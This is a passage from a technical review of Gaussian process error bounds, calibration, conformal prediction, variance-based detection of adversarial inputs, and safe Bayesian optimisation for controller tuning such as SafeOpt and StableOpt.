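| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise 99% interval | Drawn from the prior | Gaussian | 0.26 | 2.05 |
| Lederer and colleagues | Drawn from the prior | Gaussian | 0.61 | 4.57 |
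| Log-determinant bound | Norm at most 2 | Sub-Gaussian | 0.57 | 4.56 |
| Fiedler and colleagues, √N bound | Norm at most 2 | Sub-Gaussian | 0.58 | 1.82 |
| Teutsch and colleagues | Norm at most 2 | Sub-Gaussian | 0.59 | 1.95 |
| Lahr and colleagues | Norm at most 2 | At most 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.43 |

Each of the probabilistic figures can be improved at x = 0. With one measurement, the same random error affects every prediction, so no grid is needed. If the noise is exactly Gaussian, the split used by Teutsch and colleagues then gives a uniform bound of 0.27.

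If an engineer measures at x = 0 a hundred times, averaging reduces the probabilistic bound to about 0.07 whatever the readings are, while the hard-limit bound depends on their spread. If the readings run from 0.91 to 1.08, f(0) must lie between 0.98 and 1.01, because no reading is more than 0.1 from the truth. If all hundred readings equal 1, f(0) could still be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, since the sensor might have a constant offset. With such an offset, the probabilistic bound would be wrong because it assumes that the noise has mean zero.

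The main drawback of the optimal bound is its computation time. In a test based on a quadrotor in wind, Lahr and colleagues computed the bound by convex optimisation in 0.66 seconds on average with 100 data points and in 303 seconds with 1,000. An earlier method that ignored the connection between wind errors in the two directions took 0.02 and 2.7 seconds, but gave looser bounds.

### Keeping a bound with large datasets

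Sparse GPs need much less computation than exact GPs, but Jagdt and colleagues found no scalable approximation with a uniform bound on the gap to the true function. Inducing-point methods have pointwise error bounds but not uniform ones. Methods that divide the domain among local models have problems at the boundaries between them.

An alternative replaces the kernel with a finite set of sine and cosine waves at fixed, evenly spaced frequencies. GP regression then becomes linear regression with M features, which requires inverting an M × M matrix regardless of the number of measurements. The error bound has the log-determinant form plus two corrections for the part of f that the chosen waves cannot represent. For the squared exponential kernel, the size of that part has an explicit bound. Earlier methods drew the frequencies at random or tuned them to the data, and so had no such bound on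 the posterior error.

The number of features grows quickly with input dimension. Keeping all frequencies within five grid steps of zero requires 11 features for one input and roughly 16,000 for five inputs. The approximation also makes the model periodic, so the period must be comfortably longer than the domain.

Discarding data is a simpler option. Fiedler and colleagues note that their theorem applies to a GP trained on a subset of the measurements, while Lahr and colleagues say that probabilistic bounds cannot handle such subsets. Whether a probabilistic bound holds depends on how the subset is chosen. It holds if the inputs were fixed in advance and the choice depends only on them, because the remaining noise is still random. A rule that drops surprising outputs changes the noise distribution and invalidates the bound. The hard-limit bounds hold for any subset.

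### When B is a guess

B has little effect on the bound near the data but a large effect away from them. In the running example, doubling B from 2 to 4 raises the bound of Teutsch and colleagues from 0.59 to 0.61 at x = 0, and from 1.95 to 3.54 at x = 1.

If B is set below the function's true norm, the bound can fail with certainty rather than with probability δ. The function at the start of this section has norm 1.80. Assuming B = 1 would give an error bound of about 1.04 at x = 5, where the actual error is 1.5 regardless of the noise.

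Measurements can show that B is too small but never that it is large enough. With a noise limit of 0.1, the reading of 1 implies that f(0) is at least 0.9, so no function with norm below 0.9 fits. In the formula of Lahr and colleagues, this conflict produces a negative number under the square root for some choice of σᵢ. Every B above 0.9 is consistent with the reading, and a large enough B allows a hill of any given height at x = 5. Held-out data help only at the inputs they cover.

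Srinivas and colleagues mention a standard remedy for an unknown B, guessing a value and doubling it when it proves too small. That works for their purpose because an optimiser only loses some performance while the guess is wrong. In a safety-critical system, an accident may be the evidence that B was too small. Fiedler and colleagues hope to derive B from knowledge of the physical system but leave the method to future work. In practice, papers assume B is known. Sangeerth and colleagues, writing in November 2026, do so for each component of the dynamics, and they fit the hyperparameters by marginal likelihood and then hold them fixed. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, the usual choice of multiplier is heuristic, though often useful.

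### When the hyperparameters are fitted

Fitting is risky with few data. In the running example, the marginal likelihood of the single measurement does not depend on the length-scale, so an optimiser would return whatever value it started from. Changing the length-scale from 1 to 3 lowers the error bound at x = 1 from 1.95 to 1.17, with no evidence to support the change.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong length-scale by generating 50 functions with length-scale 0.2 and fitting a GP with length-scale 0.5. At δ = 0.1, two of the functions left the error band more often than the bound allows, and at δ = 0.0001, 13 did. Excess failures became more common because lowering δ reduces the allowed failure rate but widens the band only slightly, which does not make up for the wrong length-scale. They found no excess failures when they generated the test functions in the more usual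 way, as random sums of kernels, so a simulation study can miss the problem entirely.

Their further claim that too short a length-scale is harmless with the same B is not quite right, because a function's norm depends on the kernel. The function exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under the kernel with length-scale 1, but 1.23 under the one with length-scale 0.5. A short length-scale is safe if B grows by a factor of √(ℓ_true/ℓ_model) for each input dimension. With ten input dimensions and length-scales half their true size, the total factor is 32.

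For kernels that differ in other ways, Fiedler and colleagues prove a robust version of the bound that needs a limit on the largest difference between the true kernel and the model's. The resulting band contained every function in their test, but its average width was about 95. For comparison, a function with norm 2, as in their illustrated example, always lies in a band of width 4.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, treat the length-scales as uncertain quantities with a prior of their own. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over length-scales, from which they take a range with high probability, say from ℓ_short to ℓ_long. The error bound is then

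g (b + 2‖y‖/σ) √v_short(x), with g² = ℓ_long/ℓ_short in one dimension.

Here b is the largest multiplier that any length-scale in the range would need, and v_short is the variance under the shortest one. The extra term covers the disagreement between posterior means with different length-scales, and it can dominate the bound. In the running example, with length-scales from 0.5 to 2, it adds 4.0 to the bound at x = 0, although the posterior mean there is the same for every length-scale. Capone and colleagues recommend replacing the term with the disagreement found by trying several length-scales. This is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the bound holds for every length-scale in the range.

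In their experiments, the bound did significantly better than both a standard GP and one that averages over hyperparameters. The bound treats the true function as random, and they see no straightforward equivalent for a fixed function, which has no distribution over hyperparameters to narrow down. The prior over length-scales must also give some weight to the true length-scale. With little data, the range of length-scales will be nearly as wide as that prior.

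### Errors in the training inputs

The bounds so far assume that the recorded training inputs are exact, and *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* states this in its set-up. A robot that learns from its own sensors violates the assumption, because the state it records with each measurement is also a noisy reading. There seems to be no published uniform error bound designed for this case.

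The RKHS norm offers a way to build one. Suppose each true input is within a distance ρ of the recorded one. For a squared exponential kernel, f then differs between the two by at most Bsρ/ℓ, where s is the square root of the amplitude. One can treat that difference as extra output noise with a hard limit. In the running example with B = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 0.1. Under the assumptions of Lahr and colleagues, the total noise limit doubles to 0.2, and the half-width at x = 0 also doubles.

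The extra noise violates the randomness assumption of the probabilistic bounds. A sensor with a constant offset shifts every input in the same direction, and averaging does not remove the effect. The bound therefore needs a separate term for this noise, equal to Bsρ/ℓ times the sum of the absolute weights |hᵢ(x)|. This term raises the bound of Teutsch and colleagues at x = 0 from 0.59 to 0.69. An error in the test input needs no such term because T already covers it.

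## Testing calibration, and whether high variance reveals an attack

Error bounds for the true function depend on assumptions, such as a limit on its RKHS norm, that data can refute but never confirm. Comparing the model's predicted uncertainty with new observations is a more direct check. A GP is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. The fraction of intervals that contain the true value is called coverage.

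Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, define coverage as an average over inputs. They treat the function as fixed and draw a new input at random from a stated distribution. Coverage is the probability that the interval at that input contains the function's value. They chose this definition because it is testable. One outcome at a single new input can't refute a GP's prediction, because the GP gives some probability to every range of values.

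### Measuring coverage and width

1. Before fitting the model, set aside test inputs that represent the conditions in which the system will operate.
2. Fit the GP, including its hyperparameters, to the remaining data.
3. At each test input, compute the interval, and record its width and whether it contains the measured output.
4. Repeat this for several levels, such as 50%, 90% and 99%, and compare the observed coverage with each.

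Coverage has to be measured on test points, not training points, because a GP fitted to noise-free data reproduces every training output exactly and so has 100% coverage there regardless of the model. The test set also has to be large enough to estimate coverage precisely. If the true coverage is 90%, the standard error of the estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 independent test inputs and about 0.5 with 4,000.

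Noise in the test outputs can hide miscalibration, because an interval for a noisy measurement must use the variance v(x) + σ². Suppose that v(x) is 0.0025 when it should be 0.01, so that the standard deviation for the function is half what it should be. A 90% interval for the function then covers only 59% of its values. But if the noise variance σ² is 0.1, a 90% interval for the measurements still covers 88.8% of them, and few test sets are large enough to distinguish this from 90%. Averaging 100 readings at each test input would reduce the coverage to 65% and expose the error.

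A finer test uses the whole predicted distribution. For each test input, it computes the predicted probability of a value below the observed one. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near both ends when the predicted intervals are too narrow, and in the middle when the intervals are too wide. A model can pass this test and still predict poorly. Pion and Vazquez give the example of a constant function c on [0, 1], with a predicted mean of c + Φ⁻¹(x) and a standard deviation of 1. This model is perfectly calibrated, although its mean ranges over every real number.

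An interval's width matters as well as its coverage, because an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the true value. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) therefore checks coverage first and then width, and looks for intervals that are narrow near the training data and wider elsewhere.

Coverage and average width can favour the wrong model even when used together. Suppose a GP predicts a vehicle's stopping distance. Nine tenths of the test stops are on dry road, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the rest are on ice, where it is 5 metres. An interval of ±0.28 metres everywhere has 90% coverage overall, but only 4% on ice. Using ±0.16 metres on dry road and ±8.2 metres on ice gives 90% coverage on each surface. These intervals are safer, but their average half-width is 0.97 metres, more than three times as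 large. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues more generally that this pair of measures has inherent limitations. For safety work, an engineer should report coverage separately for each condition that matters.

### What overconfidence costs

A controller with a 1% limit on violations typically keeps the predicted value 2.33 standard deviations from the danger threshold. If the stated standard deviation is half the true one, the real margin is 1.16 standard deviations, and the system crosses the threshold about 12% of the time. With a stricter limit, the same error multiplies the violation rate by a larger factor.

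| Intended violation rate | Actual rate if the stated standard deviation is half the true one |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.9% |

An error of this size is easy to detect. In 50 held-out cases with a 1% limit, it would produce about six violations on average instead of 0.5. Confirming that the limit holds takes more data. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% requires 299 cases without a violation, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. Very strict limits therefore depend on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, which an ordinary calibration test barely examines.

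Overstating uncertainty is safe but limits what the controller can do. If the stated standard deviation is twice the true one, the controller keeps twice the necessary margin and may reject tasks it could do safely.

### Why fitted hyperparameters cause overconfidence

Maximising the marginal likelihood selects one set of hyperparameters and ignores the uncertainty about them. Suppose two measurements at x = 0 and x = 1 both return 1, with the amplitude fixed at 1 and the noise variance at 0.01. The likelihood keeps rising as the length-scale grows, so the fit tends towards a constant function. In the limit, the likelihood is only 6.4 times that for a length-scale of 1, which is weak evidence from two points. But the fitted model gives a standard deviation of 0.07 at every input, however far from the measurements, whereas a length-scale of 1 gives nearly 1 at x = 5.

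More data does not always fix this. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (2019) studies the squared exponential kernel in an idealised model with continuous observations. According to Pion and Vazquez, it shows that when the marginal likelihood sets the length-scale, the coverage of the GP's credible sets can fall to zero for a large class of functions. They also cite a result that, for Matérn-type kernels with only the amplitude fitted, the ratio of the error to the stated standard deviation can grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of data points. This is a worst-case limit, and typical functions may do much better.

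*Multi-fidelity Gaussian process surrogate modeling for regression problems in physics* (2024) reports that fitting a GP by marginal likelihood often gives an acceptable prediction error but too small a variance. A GP's intervals can also be too narrow in some places and too wide in others. In an illustration from *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023), a 95% interval contained less than 80% of the data, yet it was far wider than necessary away from the training points.

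### Rescaling and recalibration

The simplest remedy is to multiply every variance by the same number. *Leveraging Locality and Robustness to Achieve Massively Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) rescales the kernel's amplitude and the noise variance by the same factor, which leaves the posterior mean unchanged. The factor that maximises the likelihood of the calibration data is the average of the ratio (y − μ)²/σ², where σ² is the predicted variance. If the predicted standard deviation is half the true one everywhere, this average is about 4, and rescaling corrects the error completely.

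Multiplying every predicted variance by the same factor can't correct errors that differ between regions. Suppose the inputs are split evenly between two regions, and the stated standard deviation is half the true one in the first and twice the true one in the second. The factor is 2.1, and after rescaling, a limit meant to be exceeded 1% of the time is exceeded 4.5% of the time in the first region and practically never in the second.

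Isotonic regression, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes alongside variance scaling, also works when the errors are not Gaussian. It fits an increasing curve from the stated probabilities to the observed ones. If only 88% of outcomes fall below the stated 99% quantile, the curve maps 99% to 88%, and a user who needs a true 99% quantile uses the higher stated quantile that the curve maps to 99%.

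Capone and colleagues use two sets of hyperparameters. The first gives the posterior mean as usual. The second is fitted to held-out data and determines only the interval widths, using a quantity computed like the posterior variance. For each quantile level, the method chooses the length-scales and a multiplier that bring the quantile as close to the mean as possible while keeping the required share of held-out points below it. Changing the length-scales changes where the intervals are wide, which a single factor cannot do. In the example with two equal measurements, held-out data far from them could shorten the length-scale for the widths without affecting the predictions. In their experiments, the intervals were tighter than those of several existing methods, with similar calibration.

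### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals from past errors without assuming that the model is correct or that the errors are Gaussian. In the split version, the engineer fits the GP on one part of the data and computes a score for each point in the other part, such as the absolute error |y − μ(x)|. With n scores and a target coverage of 1 − α, the radius is the score with rank

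r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 scores and a target of 90%, r is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the interval for a new input is μ(x) plus or minus the 90th smallest score.

The proof only uses ranks. Suppose the new point's unknown score is ranked with the 99 calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If all orderings of the 100 scores are equally likely and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score if it is among the 90 smallest of the 100, which has probability 90/100.

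Under the same formula, stricter coverage requires more data. At 99% coverage, the interval is infinite with fewer than 99 scores, and with exactly 99 the radius is the largest score. At 99.9%, the minimum is 999 scores.

Ranking absolute errors gives the same radius at every input, about 0.28 metres in the stopping example. Dividing each error by the GP's standard deviation before ranking makes the radius scale with the model's uncertainty. If the 90th smallest scaled error is 3.29, twice the Gaussian value of 1.645, the GP's standard deviations are too small by a factor of two at the 90% level.

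The ranks rely on the calibration points and the new point being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The GP's hyperparameters must also come from separate data. Pion and Vazquez tested a conformal method on a standard six-input function and found that its average coverage matched the target with independently chosen hyperparameters. When they chose the hyperparameters on the same data, coverage was worse for small datasets, but the difference nearly vanished beyond about 120 points.

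They also compared the GP's own intervals with full conformal prediction, which leaves out one point at a time instead of splitting the data. They used 20 training points per input dimension, 4,000 test inputs and 100 repetitions, and fitted the hyperparameters on the training data. The target coverage was 95%.

| Test function | GP coverage | Conformal coverage | Conformal width relative to GP |
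| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldstein–Price | 88% | 93% | 1.59 |
| Ackley, 4 inputs | 93% | 93% | 0.99 |
| Hartmann, 3 inputs | 95% | 94% | 0.99 |
| Dixon–Price, 4 inputs | 92% | 93% | 1.06 |
| Rosenbrock, 6 inputs | 91% | 93% | 1.08 |
| Branin | 100% | 96% | 0.60 |

The conformal intervals were wider where the GP was overconfident and narrower where it was too cautious. Most still had slightly less than 95% coverage, as expected when data are reused. Width also depended heavily on the conformal method. On Branin, two methods reached the 90% coverage target, but one's intervals were over three times as wide as the other's.

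### What the average hides

The conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as inputs, but an engineer has only one calibration set, and its coverage may be below that average. With 99 scores and continuous errors, the actual coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, so it falls between about 85% and 94% for nine in ten calibration sets. Using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th would give at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) raises the same objection to guarantees that hold only in expectation, because they can fail for a particular deployment when the variance is high.

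Averaging over inputs is harder to avoid. Marques and Berenson (2026) explain in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* that, from finite data and without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the target coverage at every individual input unless it returns useless intervals. Local conformal prediction compromises by dividing the inputs into groups and computing a separate radius for each, so that coverage holds on average within every group. In the stopping example, calibrating dry road and ice separately would restore 90% coverage on ice, but only if there were enough icy stops.

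Marques and Berenson tested this on a simulated robot moving over normal and slippery ground, using a Gaussian model of its motion that was accurate only on normal ground. A decision tree grouped situations by the robot's velocity, its action and what its sensor showed ahead. The calibration data came entirely from other maps, and the target was 90%.

| Method | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground |
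| --- | --- | --- |
| No calibration | 90% | 6% |
| One radius for all inputs | 100% | 62% to 72% |
| Local radii | 91% | 91% to 94% |

The single radius performed poorly in both places. On normal ground, its regions had 40 to 53 times the ideal volume, while the local regions were at most 5% larger than ideal. The test states came from a grid much like the calibration grid, so the figures do not show what happens when a controller chooses where to go. The guarantee also covers only one step ahead.

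### When a controller chooses the data

Closed-loop control breaks exchangeability because the controller's actions determine which states the system visits next. If the vehicle in the stopping example starts spending half its time on ice, the coverage of ±0.28 metres falls from 90% to 52%, although neither the model nor the roads have changed. Recalibrating does not solve this, because a new radius changes the controller, which changes the data again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this circularity for a robot near a pedestrian, who reacts differently when the robot uses a new safety distance.

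If the engineer knows how the distribution will change, weighted conformal prediction can correct for it. For example, if ice became five times as common, each calibration stop on ice would count five times as much. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that these weights are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly with many input dimensions.

Adaptive conformal prediction instead reacts to errors as they occur. After each step, it updates the level α_k, from which it computes the next radius:

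α_{k+1} = α_k + η(α − e_k),

where α is the target error rate, η is a learning rate, and e_k is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_k and so widens the next interval. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, applied this to a robot whose motion they learned with an approximate GP. Their radius covers the error in the predicted safety margin, so it accounts for noise and model error together.

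The adaptive guarantee applies only to the average error rate over time. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a thousand steps without a miss raise α_k from 0.05 to 0.55, which makes the intervals very narrow. If conditions then change, the intervals can miss up to 58 times in a row before they become infinite. The error rate over the whole run would be 5.5%, close to the target, but a robot could crash on the first miss. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) says that adaptive methods generally fail to give probabilistic guarantees for control. *Neural Barriers* (2026) reports that an online controller's coverage fell short at first and converged later, and addresses this by training the first model on enough data beforehand.

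Simulations have nevertheless been encouraging. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers that steer a simulated mobile robot and quadrotor past an obstacle under three kinds of noise, with 100 runs for each combination. A controller that ignored the noise never succeeded with the robot and succeeded in 40% to 45% of runs with the quadrotor. Two adaptive conformal controllers succeeded in every run. One of them used separate upper and lower error estimates, which let it pass closer to the obstacle. With 100 successes in 100 runs, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is above 97% in those conditions, but this is little evidence of how the controllers would handle a sudden change after a long quiet period.

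*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) notes that earlier adaptive methods for safe control cover only one step, and develops a multi-step version. Adding up the risks of separate steps is possible but wasteful, because keeping the total risk over 20 steps below 10% then requires 99.5% coverage at each step, and so at least 199 scores per step. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, instead give each recorded run one score, the largest of its weighted step errors. Steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

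The cleanest solution is to freeze the controller and test it on complete runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) draws independent starting states from the deployment distribution and counts the runs that enter a failure state. If none of 299 runs fails, the probability of a safe run is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. This bound needs no assumption about the GP, but any later change to the controller or its surroundings invalidates it.

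### Rejecting inputs with high variance

A GP's variance is high far from its training data, so one defence is to reject any input whose variance exceeds a threshold. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) found that even unoptimised thresholds on a GP's uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) found that Bayesian neural networks were uncertain about adversarial inputs, and proposed using this uncertainty to detect them.

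Attackers can respond by searching for misclassified inputs that don't look suspicious. According to Cardelli and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner did this in 2017 against detectors for Bayesian neural networks. Grosse, Smith and colleagues were much less hopeful in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) than they had been a year earlier in *How Wrong Am I?*. They used a GP classifier because its uncertainty varies smoothly with the input, which helps an attacker who follows gradients. They showed that the classifier's confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when its output is wrong.

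To see why, suppose a GP with length-scale 1 and noise variance 0.01 has two training points, labelled +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2. The predicted class is the sign of the mean.

| Input | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, the original | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

Moving the input from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the predicted label without changing the variance. Moving it to 1.5 lowers the variance, because 1.5 is closer to a training point of the other class, so the attacked input looks more trustworthy than the original. The variance does not depend on the training labels, so it cannot show that an input has crossed from one class to another.

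Cardelli and colleagues used their bounds on the posterior variance to examine the defence. They took the most prominent patch in each of three MNIST images, allowed each pixel in it to change by up to 0.15, and divided the highest variance in the resulting region by the variance at the original image. This ratio rose consistently as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images. It fell rapidly and then levelled off as they increased the depth of the corresponding neural network from one layer to ten. They suggested that more data may help detection and that more complex architectures may undermine it, which could explain the mixed results of such defences.

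The second conclusion is better supported than the first. An attack is easiest to detect where the variance is highest, so an attacker would choose a point with lower variance. A ratio near 1 therefore means that no attack in the region stands out, but a high ratio does not mean that every attack does. The ratio can also rise because its denominator falls. In the running example with one measurement at x = 0, the ratio over T = [−0.3, 0.3] is about 10. Repeating that measurement a hundred times raises the ratio to about 860, but a detector with a fixed threshold would gain nothing, because the highest variance in T falls from 0.095 to 0.086.

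Proving that a detector works requires a different calculation, which must show that every input in T either gets the correct label or has a variance above the threshold. Branch and bound could check this by splitting T until each box satisfies one condition or the other. The lower bound on the variance would be the difficult part because it is loose on large boxes.

Newer detectors do better against standard attacks. *USAD* (2026) combines measures of uncertainty with a statistical test. Its detection rate against AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, was 75% at the smallest of eight disturbance sizes and 99.8% at the next. Against a simpler iterative attack, the rates were 20% and 63% at those sizes and 96% at the third, so small disturbances are still hard to detect. Given the experience of 2017 and 2018, high rates against attacks designed only to fool a classifier are weak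 evidence that a detector will catch attackers who know about it and try to avoid it.

### Expected inputs and chosen inputs

A GP with excellent calibration can still fail to detect attacks, because calibration is an average over expected inputs and an attacker can choose an input where the GP is wrong. If a GP's 90% intervals miss at 400 of 4,000 random test inputs, they are perfectly calibrated, but an attacker needs only one miss and may be able to find one deliberately. High variance does reveal many disturbed inputs that were not chosen to evade the detector, which explains the early successes.

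Selection can ruin calibration even without an attacker. Suppose an optimiser compares 100 equally good settings, and the prediction errors are independent with the stated standard deviation. A 90% interval contains the truth 90% of the time at a setting chosen in advance, but only 0.6% of the time at the setting with the highest prediction, because the optimiser has selected the largest overestimate.

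Calibration and a robustness certificate can be combined when a sensor is disturbed. Suppose split conformal prediction gives a radius q on undisturbed data, and the true state x lies in a region T around the sensor's reading. Then, with probability at least 90%, the true output lies between (the minimum of μ over T) − q and (the maximum of μ over T) + q, whichever reading the attacker produces. A uniform error bound can be combined with a certificate in the same way. In the running example, where the mean ranges from 0.947 to 0.990 over T = [−0.3, 0.3], a radius of 0.2 would give an interval from 0.75 to 1.19.

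This works because the attacker changes only the reading, so the true state is still exchangeable with the calibration data. A spammer who writes the whole message also chooses the true input, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies. A uniform error bound would still hold if its assumptions about the function are correct.

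## Optimising a system safely when its settings will be disturbed

An engineer tuning a machine by trial picks each new setting after seeing how the earlier ones did. This invalidates pointwise calibration, so safe tuning needs error bounds that hold for every setting at once. Those bounds are still not enough if the machine applies a slightly different setting from the one the engineer chose.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates controller tuning with a cart that balances a pole. The controller has four gains, and the engineer varies one between −10 and −2. In each 30-second trial the cart must jump to new positions, and a formula turns its recorded motion into a score, where lower is better. Bayesian optimisation fits a GP to the score as a function of the gain, then uses the GP to choose the next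 gain to try. The review covers 110 studies that used this method on real hardware, which a bad setting can break.

The examples below use an invented controller with one gain. Its performance changes linearly between these points, and performance below 2 damages the machine.

| Gain | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 10 | −10 |

There is a plateau between gains 1 and 4 and a tall, narrow peak at 6. Gains below 0.33 and above 6.4 are unsafe. At the start, the engineer knows only that a gain of 2 is safe.

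### How SafeOpt expands the safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for this problem. SafeOpt needs a finite list of settings with at least one known to be safe, a safety threshold h, and a Lipschitz constant L that limits how steeply performance can change. In the example, h is 2 and L is 20. Each round has six steps.

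1. Use a uniform error bound to compute a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) on the performance of each setting x. If an earlier round gave a tighter limit, keep it.
2. Add a setting x' to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L|x − x'| ≥ h.
3. Mark the possible maximisers, which are the safe settings whose upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit in the safe set.
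4. Mark the possible expanders. These are the safe settings x for which u(x) − L|x − x'| ≥ h for some x' outside the safe set, so that a good result at x could make x' safe.
5. Try the marked setting with the widest gap between its limits.
6. Add the result to the GP's data.

Suppose trials at gain 2 put its performance between 5 and 7. Performance can fall by at most 20 per unit of gain, so every gain within (5 − 2)/20 = 0.15 of gain 2 is safe and joins the set. If performance is as high as 7, that distance could be 0.25, so gain 2 is still an expander and may be worth another trial.

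SafeOpt is guaranteed, with a stated probability, to try only safe settings and, after enough trials, to recommend one close to the best it could have reached safely. With gains spaced 0.01 apart, it can cross the dip at gain 5 only after estimating the performance there to within 0.8. If the dip went below 2, SafeOpt could never reach the peak.

In this example, the theorem's "enough trials" means more than 100,000 when the noise standard deviation and the required accuracy are both 0.1. Real runs need far fewer, and the safety part of the guarantee doesn't depend on this number. In tests on 100 functions drawn from a known GP, Sui and colleagues found that SafeOpt very rarely tried an unsafe setting in 100 rounds, while an ordinary optimiser did so repeatedly. They also tested SafeOpt on measurements of spinal stimulation in injured rats, where bad electrode settings are often painful.

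*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to flying robots, using the existing controller as the safe starting point. Many roboticists use a variant that needs no Lipschitz constant and accepts a setting as safe when its own lower limit is above h. This variant makes one fewer assumption, but its safety depends entirely on the GP's error bound.

### A safe setting with unsafe neighbours

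Cardelli and colleagues noted that SafeOpt's guarantee no longer holds once noise corrupts the chosen setting. In the example, SafeOpt would eventually recommend a gain of about 6, where performance is 10. If the machine can apply a gain up to 0.5 away from the one it receives, performance may fall as low as 0. Any gain between 1.5 and 3.5 would keep performance at 6.

An error can matter without being adversarial. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, a machine set to a gain of 6 exceeds 6.4 in 2.3% of runs.

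Tuning may be riskier than using the final setting, because SafeOpt deliberately tries settings near the edge of the safe set to find out whether that set can expand. A gain of 6.3 is safe, with a performance of 4, but an error of 0.2 would raise the gain to 6.5.

SafeOpt already computes the distance needed to check whether a setting can withstand the machine's own errors. If the lower limit at a setting is l, every setting within a distance of (l − h)/L counts as safe. At the peak, this distance is at most 0.4. The algorithm uses it to enlarge the safe set, but not to make that check.

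### Maximising the worst case

Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, changed the objective. Instead of the setting with the highest performance, they look for the one whose worst performance within a distance r is highest:

max over x of [min over |x' − x| ≤ r of f(x')].

With r = 0.5, gain 6 scores 0 and gain 2.5 scores 6, so the plateau wins.

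In each round, StableOpt first finds the setting with the best worst case according to the upper confidence limits, which is an optimistic guess at where to look. It then runs the trial at the nearby point with the lowest lower confidence limit, where that guess is most likely to fail. After the last round, it reports the setting with the best worst case according to the lower limits.

The reported setting's worst case is, with a stated probability, within a chosen error of the best worst case any setting could achieve. For the squared exponential kernel, halving that error takes roughly four times as many trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better.

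One test of StableOpt used a two-input polynomial with a peak value of 20.82. A disturbance of length 0.5 can reduce the value at the peak to −22.34, but the value at the most robust point never falls below −4.33 under a disturbance of that size. In runs of 100 rounds, averaged over 100 repetitions, StableOpt came much closer to the robust point than four alternatives, which ended up near the peak. StableOpt also did best at finding a way for a robot to push an object to a target that could be in either of two places.

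The approach suits simulators better than real machines because StableOpt has no safety threshold and its second choice deliberately targets settings that could perform badly. In the example, it might well run a trial at gain 6.5 to learn how bad the settings near the peak are. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes the same max-min idea for choosing production recipes when actual operating conditions drift from the intended ones. A failed trial there may only ruin a batch.

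StableOpt also requires r to be known. If the engineer assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.5, a gain of 5.95 appears best, with a worst case of 9. The true worst case at that gain is about 1, which is unsafe.

### Aiming for a target instead

Often nobody knows how large the disturbances will be, but a user can say what performance would be good enough. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) starts from such a target, τ, and defines two ways of trying to maintain it despite disturbances.

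The first measures a setting's *fragility*, the smallest k for which

f(x') ≥ τ − k|x' − x| for every x'.

A setting with low fragility may miss the target when disturbed, but only in proportion to the disturbance. A second measure, the *critical radius*, is the largest disturbance under which the setting still meets the target, and it gives no guarantee for larger disturbances.

With a target of 5, the two measures favour different gains on the plateau.

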